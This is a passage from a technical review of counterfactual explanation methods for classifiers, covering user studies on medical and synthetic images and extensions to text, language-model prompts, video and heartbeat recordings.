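The advantage in predictions is very large, but the edited X-ray nearly reveals the classifier's answer. The GAN changed that answer for 94.7% of the test images, so an edit almost always moves the image towards the class the classifier did not choose. If the lungs get cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have called the original healthy. To use this rule, participants had to understand that cloudiness means pneumonia, but they could use it only while the explanation was on the screen. Heat maps don't give this clue, because they highlight similar areas of the lungs for both answers. Asking for predictions on new X-rays without explanations would have been a stricter test.

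Participants' descriptions are better evidence of understanding. Two annotators checked whether each participant had identified cloudy or clear lungs as the deciding feature. People who had seen heat maps often named the abdomen, the spine or other organs instead. Unlike the edits, the heat maps showed only where to look and not what had to change.

Trust was also a poor guide to understanding in this study. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the group with edited X-rays did, but predicted its answers far less well. Every group had an explanation, so the study can't show whether LIME and LRP helped at all.

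### Finding the classifier's faults

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could find out which features a classifier relied on. The images showed two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs turns inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In the training data, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks also correlated with its class, but its posture and the background did not.

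The researchers could redraw a picture with one attribute changed, so they could measure how much the classifier relied on that attribute. Changing the legs altered 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour altered 7.1%, and changing the block shape altered 3.9%.

The classifier was an invertible network, so the program could change a picture's features to shift its score, then run the network backwards to produce the altered picture without a separate generator.

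A second group of participants saw a grid of 50 unedited pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A third group saw concepts that software had discovered in the network, illustrated by highlighted regions in example pictures. The researchers excluded people who had copied their answers or badly misunderstood the task, which left 192 of the 240 who completed the study. The remaining participants labelled each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The table shows how many were right.

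| Attribute | Relevant? | Edits | Picture grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, the edits did not do significantly better (p = 0.44) than the grid, which anyone can make by sorting pictures. They helped people find the colour bias, the kind of fault users most need to notice, but also led more people to wrongly blame the background. Sixt and colleagues hadn't planned to compare single attributes, so these results are less certain than the overall one, though the differences for legs, colour and background remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

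Participants made mistakes about the background because the edits changed it slightly. A separate network measured how much each attribute changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for colour and 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 dismissed it as too subtle. They could not tell from the edits how large a change had to be before it mattered. Printing the measured amounts beside the picture might have helped.

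Some of the mistakes about posture may be due to the question, because posture did affect the classifier's answers. Bending the animal changed 3.6% of them, almost as many as changing the block shape did. Sixt and colleagues count only shape as relevant because its effect had a fairly consistent direction, while bending raised or lowered the score at random.

Many participants also assumed that a feature could matter only if it held in every picture. They reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in red and blue, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Better pictures alone won't correct this mistake, because a shortcut can have many exceptions.

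### How people edit the pictures themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the explanations themselves. They took 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread and told 42 computer science students the wrong and right answers. The students had to change each digit, by drawing or erasing, so that the classifier would label it correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes.

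The students made larger changes than the 2018 Contrastive Explanation Method and two similar methods, even when they were trying to make small ones. A fourth method, which searches the latent space of a VAE, changed the pictures about as much as the students did, or more. But the students' digits were much more typical of the correct class, so an edit can be as large as a human one without resembling it. When the researchers ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off, its average confidence in the correct class was 0.94 for the students' edits, 0.59 for the 2018 method and 0.33 for the VAE method.

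In a pilot study, five people edited 30 quick drawings of objects. When the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades, while the automatic methods made barely visible changes or found no solution. In both studies, people drew more often than they erased. This fits the idea behind pertinent negatives, although many of the quick drawings were unfinished, which encouraged people to add to them.

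These results don't show that people understand large edits better. The students were showing the program what a 5 looks like, not working out why it had answered "3". As Delaney and colleagues describe it, the editing tool gave no feedback from the classifier, so even the students who tried to make the smallest change couldn't know how small it could be. The comparison used the average of all the students' edits for each digit, which may look more typical than any single student's drawing.

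### What clinicians have judged

Clinicians have mostly judged whether edited scans look right. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to pick out the edited photograph from sets of one edited and two real ones. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists found 90.4% of the edits made by an older method that didn't use a diffusion model.

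The specialists spotted photographs edited to look healthy more easily than those edited to look diseased. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model smooths the retina when it removes damage and sometimes leaves traces behind. Adding damage convincingly may therefore be easier than removing it, at least in these images. The method was also less convincing on cross-sectional scans of the retina, where specialists identified the edited image more often than chance.

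In a further test, five ophthalmologists decided whether photographs showed disease that needed a referral. They were correct on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones. This comparison probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers used only edits that more than five participants had previously taken for real photographs. The test also used only 20 photographs of each kind, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

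A diffusion model's ability to draw a convincing lesion doesn't show that the clinician knows what the classifier responds to. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) describes a related check, in which hospital radiologists judged whether StylEx-based edits of chest X-rays were clinically relevant. A faithful explanation can even do badly on such a check. If a classifier relied on scanner stripes, an accurate edit would add them, and a radiologist would rightly call them clinically irrelevant.

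*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a study design closer to everyday use. Two radiologists saw 240 of a classifier's predictions, each once with heat maps and once with an edited X-ray, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. It matters whether the prediction was right, because an explanation that raised confidence in correct and incorrect predictions alike would make the classifier's errors harder to catch.

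### Where the results conflict

Edited pictures had a very large advantage in the pneumonia study but no significant overall advantage in Sixt and colleagues' study. Much of the difference comes from what the edits were compared with. In both studies, they did far better than explanations that highlight regions. Only Sixt and colleagues also compared edits with ordinary pictures sorted by score, which did nearly as well.

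Two older experiments that Delaney and colleagues review also give little evidence that contrasts help people. In one, 1,150 people made drawings for a program to identify. When it failed, seeing examples of the class they had meant to draw improved their understanding of the system, but seeing similar examples from other classes did not. In the other, from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, people answered 77.8% of questions correctly when shown contrasting regions, 74.3% when shown ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation. With only 26 participants, these differences were not significant.

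The studies' findings also go against the usual preference for small changes. The GAN in the pneumonia study was designed to make strong changes, and its creators think this helped people without medical training, though experts might find the results exaggerated. Delaney and colleagues' students also made large changes, and Sixt and colleagues' participants had trouble with faint ones. But a strong edit overstates how much the image had to change to get a different answer from the classifier. Showing the change gradually, with the classifier's score at each step, could make the feature visible and still reveal when the answer changed.

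Sixt and colleagues' edits changed legs, colour and block shape together, yet at least 82% of participants recognised each of them as relevant. The classifier used all three, so participants who assumed that any change they noticed mattered were right about these features, but they were wrong about the background. Single-feature edits should help most when a generator would otherwise also change things that the classifier ignores, but none of these studies compared single-feature and mixed edits for the same classifier.

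Realism has not been tested this way either. The retina study shows that specialists can mistake an edited image for a real photograph, but nobody asked them to find faults in the edit.

The evidence on whether naming the features helps is also indirect. Luss and colleagues' participants preferred explanations in words, but one of the terms used was "high cheekbones", and Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on that feature no better than chance. Participants in the StylEx study described the changes in their own words and mostly agreed, except where the change was hard to describe. To test whether names help, researchers could show two groups the same edited images for a classifier with a planted shortcut, add captions for only one group, and compare how many people in each group find the shortcut.

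## Does the approach work for text, video and time series?

To add a feature to any kind of data, a program needs a unit that people can name, a generator that fits the change to its surroundings, and a rule for what "absent" means. Text seems the easiest case, because words already have meanings. Video and time series are more like photographs, because their individual parts mean little alone. A single frame reveals little about a movement, and a single measurement reveals almost nothing about a heartbeat.

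| Data | Unit people can name | Generator | What happens to an absent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | word or phrase | language model that fills gaps | other words take its place |
| Video | movement | diffusion model that animates a still picture | another movement takes its place |
| Heartbeat recording | wave with a medical name | statistical model of plausible curves | the program redraws it with reference values |

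### Filling gaps in a sentence

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, give the example "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", to which the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", and replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper", so the word that matters depends on the foil. Few deletions work this well. Deleting "find" makes the question ungrammatical, and a classifier may respond to the broken grammar, much as image classifiers respond to black patches.

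MiCE therefore fills the gap with T5, a language model trained to restore missing pieces of text. It has two stages:

1. The program takes texts from the classifier's training data and hides the words that most affect the score for each text's label. It writes the label in front, and T5 learns to restore the hidden words.
2. To explain a new text, the program hides the most influential words and writes a different label in front. T5 fills the gaps with words that suit the new label, and the classifier scores the results.

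The program uses a binary search to look for the smallest share of words to hide, up to 55%. After the first round, it continues from the three most promising drafts. It tries hiding four different shares of the words in each draft and has T5 fill the gaps 15 times per share, which gives 180 candidates. The search stops when the classifier gives the requested label.

On film reviews, MiCE changed the classifier's answer every time, editing 17.3% of the words on average. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, it succeeded 91.5% of the time and edited 33.1% of the words. Without labels in either stage, T5's edits to film reviews more than doubled in size, to 36.9%. The labels help, but T5 also learns from them which words merely accompany each class, as happens with image generators trained on a classifier's outputs.

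One edit by MiCE showed that a classifier was using review scores as a shortcut. The classifier had labelled an enthusiastic review positive, but changing only its closing score from 7/10 to 4/10 made the label negative, although the text still praised the acting. Ross and colleagues then counted the words in 902 small edits and found that MiCE removed high scores such as 10/10 and 8/10 disproportionately often to make reviews negative. These counts are weaker evidence than the single edit, because T5, which writes MiCE's edits, had learned from the same reviews which scores go with which label.

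On 76 reviews, human editors and MiCE changed similar amounts of text (14.9% and 17.9%), but MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that the humans changed. This is not necessarily a fault in MiCE, because the humans were changing the opinion in the review, whereas MiCE only had to change the classifier's prediction.

Replacing 7/10 with 4/10 removes one score and adds another, so the edit is a counterfactual, not a pertinent negative. Most text edits are also replacements, because deleting part of a sentence usually leaves a gap that has to be filled.

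### Explaining a language model's response

A large language model writes its response freely instead of choosing from a list of classes, so a method first has to define what counts as a different answer. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, leave that choice to the user. Their method, CELL, looks for the edited prompt x that solves

minimise d(x₀, x), subject to score(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ.

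Here x₀ is the original prompt, d measures how far the edited prompt is from x₀, and LLM(x) is the response to x. The score might measure how strongly the new response contradicts the old one, or how much worse the new response is as a reply to x₀. CELL needs only the model's responses, not its gradients.

In one example, a user asked Llama 2 what tips poor people "can give to rich people" to keep them from going broke. Llama 2 advised rich people to live below their means and diversify their investments. When CELL changed the phrase to "can share with other people", Llama 2 instead recommended a budget and an emergency fund. The explanation is that Llama 2 gave investment advice because the prompt mentioned rich people.

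The simpler of CELL's two search methods cuts the prompt into pieces, here probably eight pairs of words. It hides each piece in turn, uses T5 or a similar model to fill the gap, and runs the language model on all eight new prompts. If no response scores high enough, it keeps the best edit and tries the remaining seven pieces, so two changes would take 15 runs. The other method works within a fixed number of runs, which it divides between trying new edits to the original prompt and building on promising earlier edits.

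The example also shows two weaknesses. CELL changed "to rich" to "other" and "can give" to "can share with", but the second change seems irrelevant. A user could check by running the prompt with "can give other people". The two responses don't contradict each other either, since anyone can both keep a budget and diversify investments. A separate classifier trained to detect contradictions labeled them contradictory, and CELL depends on that classifier much as CEM-MAF depends on its attribute functions.

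An example from IBM's current software, *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), shows the second problem more clearly. Asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, a model answers "Airline". After ten runs, CELL replaces "way" with "price" in the question, and the model answers "$1,099". The contradiction classifier accepts the new answer as a contradiction of the first, but it only answers a different question.

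These are CELL's results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on prompts from a collection of moral questions:

| Words per piece | Found a less preferable response | Size of edit | Found a contradiction | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 16% | 58% | 19% |
| 2 | 95% | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 68% | 32% |

The high rates for less preferable responses are unsurprising because CELL evaluates the new response as a reply to the original prompt, and a good answer to one question is usually a poor answer to another. Contradictions are a harder test. In a separate comparison, 75% to 85% of CELL's edits produced a contradiction, compared with 12% to 15% when Luss and colleagues asked the language model to suggest an edit. CELL has an advantage because it can test many prompts before choosing one.

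### Text methods of 2026

In *iFlip* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises its edit, with feedback on each attempt. Feedback that pointed out the most influential words changed the classifier's answer less often than other kinds did, and was apparently not enough when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier methods also tended to edit only some of the words that refer to a person or thing, which left the change incomplete. The meaningful unit in a text may therefore be spread over several places, even though each word is readable.

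In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models write counterfactuals for their own answers. The study measures faithfulness by the flip rate, although adversarial edits also raise that rate. It also measures the share of an edit that falls on words people marked as evidence. If people had marked only the praise in the film review, the change from 7/10 to 4/10 would score zero on this measure, although it correctly exposed the shortcut.

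*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) argues that flip rates and text similarity don't measure whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. It tests this directly, as the pneumonia study did for X-rays.

### Changing how something moves

Most diffusion methods for images start from a partly noisy copy of the original, which preserves its layout. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for textures but not for movements, because the diffusion model forms the large structures in the earliest, noisiest steps.

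They start from pure noise instead and use Wan-I2V, a diffusion model that turns a still picture into a video. The still picture is the first frame of the original video, which helps to keep the person and the scene the same. Once that frame is fixed, the starting noise z_T determines the rest of the video, so the program searches for a suitable z_T in two stages. In the first, it minimises

‖ẑ₀ − z_original‖₁,

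where ẑ₀ is the latent video that z_T produces and z_original is the latent representation of the real one. This starts the search near the original video. In the second stage, it minimises

classification loss + λ · style difference.

The style difference compares the colours of matching frames by summing over all pixels, regardless of position. A red circle can therefore move left instead of up without increasing the loss, but changing its colour increases it.

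The text prompt stays the same and never names a class. UVCE, a method for images, adjusts the prompt as well, which initially includes the name of the desired class. Wang and colleagues object that such edits partly reflect what the generator already associates with that name.

To test whether their method can change movement alone, they made 64,000 videos of a single object moving up, down, left or right. No single frame reveals the direction. They compared the method with three adaptations of classifier guidance from images to video. FVD is the video equivalent of FID.

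| Method | Flip rate | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on each frame separately | 28% | 0.28 | 160.5 | 2,072 |
| Guidance on the video, starting half noisy | 100% | 0.14 | 145.2 | 1,796 |
| Guidance on the video, starting from pure noise | 100% | 0.24 | 68.0 | 682 |
| *Back to the Feature* | 97% | 0.20 | 27.5 | 250 |

The new method produced much more realistic videos, and the object changes direction in the published examples. None of these measures shows how often that happened, though a program could easily measure it by tracking the object. The test also doesn't evaluate the first stage of the search, because Wang and colleagues set that stage to zero steps for these videos.

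The usual measures can also be badly misleading. On a classifier of facial expressions, an ordinary adversarial attack scored better than the new method on every measure, with an FVD of 0.5 against 275, although the attack added only meaningless noise.

The most useful result concerns a classifier of 60 human actions. When Wang and colleagues requested "kicking", the edited videos consistently showed someone stepping backwards without kicking. Many of the training videos labelled "kicking" show two people, one of whom steps back to dodge. The edits show that stepping backwards can be enough for the classifier to answer "kicking", but not that it ignores real kicks, since stepping backwards may simply be easier to generate. Running the classifier on real videos of people stepping backwards would be a good next check. It would also take less computation than making more edits, since a single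 four-second edit takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### Redrawing part of a heartbeat

Cardiologists divide the recording of a heartbeat into named waves, including a sharp spike called the QRS complex. Replacing this spike with a flat line would not be neutral, because a missing spike suggests a skipped heartbeat. *GRAIL* instead describes each wave by a few named features, such as its level, trend and peak. If a feature is absent, the program draws a new value for it from a reference group, such as normal heartbeats. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of plausible curves, then redraws the wave to join smoothly with its neighbours. If the reference group is the foil class, the explanation is contrastive.

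GRAIL measures how much each feature contributes to the classifier's score, rather than searching for an edit that changes the answer. It restores the features in many random orders and averages the change in the score as each one is restored. Suppose the score is −2 with the QRS complex and the T wave both redrawn, 1 with only the QRS complex restored, −1.5 with only the T wave restored, and 2 with both restored. The QRS complex adds 3 if it is restored first and 3.5 if it is restored second, so its contribution is 3.25. The T wave's contribution is 0.75, and the two add up to the full rise of 4. In 31 of 40 beats with a particular abnormality of the QRS complex, the QRS complex made the largest contribution.

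The faithfulness test removes each region and checks whether the ones ranked as important have the largest effect on the classifier. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The test can remove a region by redrawing it or by splicing in a replacement. On artificial signals, this choice determined which method scored higher, because each did well when the removal suited it. GRAIL scored 0.87 with redrawing and −0.18 with splicing, while integrated gradients scored −0.29 and 0.57. On real heartbeats, GRAIL scored highest with redrawing (0.83, against at most 0.66 for the other methods), but several other methods scored higher than GRAIL with splicing.

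The paper reports both scores so that readers can see this dependence. A more expressive generator blurs the contrast between them, as a comparison on artificial signals shows:

| Generator | Score with redrawing | Score with splicing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 | 0.754 |
| VAE | 0.610 | 0.335 | 0.275 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 | −0.009 |

The diffusion model's explanations scored highest for faithfulness on the splicing test, but the redrawing scores fell. According to *GRAIL*, the learned generators score well on splicing because the waves they draw resemble spliced ones. The experiment is small, and the diffusion model used an eighth as many random orders as the others, which probably lowered its redrawing score.

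The paper therefore also tests the Gaussian process directly by checking whether real values fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should. At the worst point, the proportions were off by 23 to 40 percentage points, even on data where GRAIL's explanations scored best. So a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that the generator models the data well.

### Which difficulties are specific to images?

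Text avoids some of the problems with photographs. A reader can see every changed word, so an edit can't consist of thousands of changes too small to notice, and the words outside the gaps stay unchanged. Neither is guaranteed for generated images, videos or time series. Even when every feature keeps its observed value, GRAIL's redrawn signal differs slightly from the real one. The program measures how much this changes the classifier's score and treats the remaining difference in shape as a separate feature, so the error appears in the explanation.

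Like images, time series have no value for "nothing here", as the flat line in the heartbeat shows. Words can be deleted from text, but the programs mostly replace them.

With text, video and time series, as with images, the explanations are limited by what the generator can produce. If a language model responds to a rare misspelling, T5 will hardly ever generate it, so CELL will probably attribute the response to some ordinary word instead. The X-ray generator that couldn't draw scanner stripes failed in the same way, and the failure is no easier to notice in fluent text.
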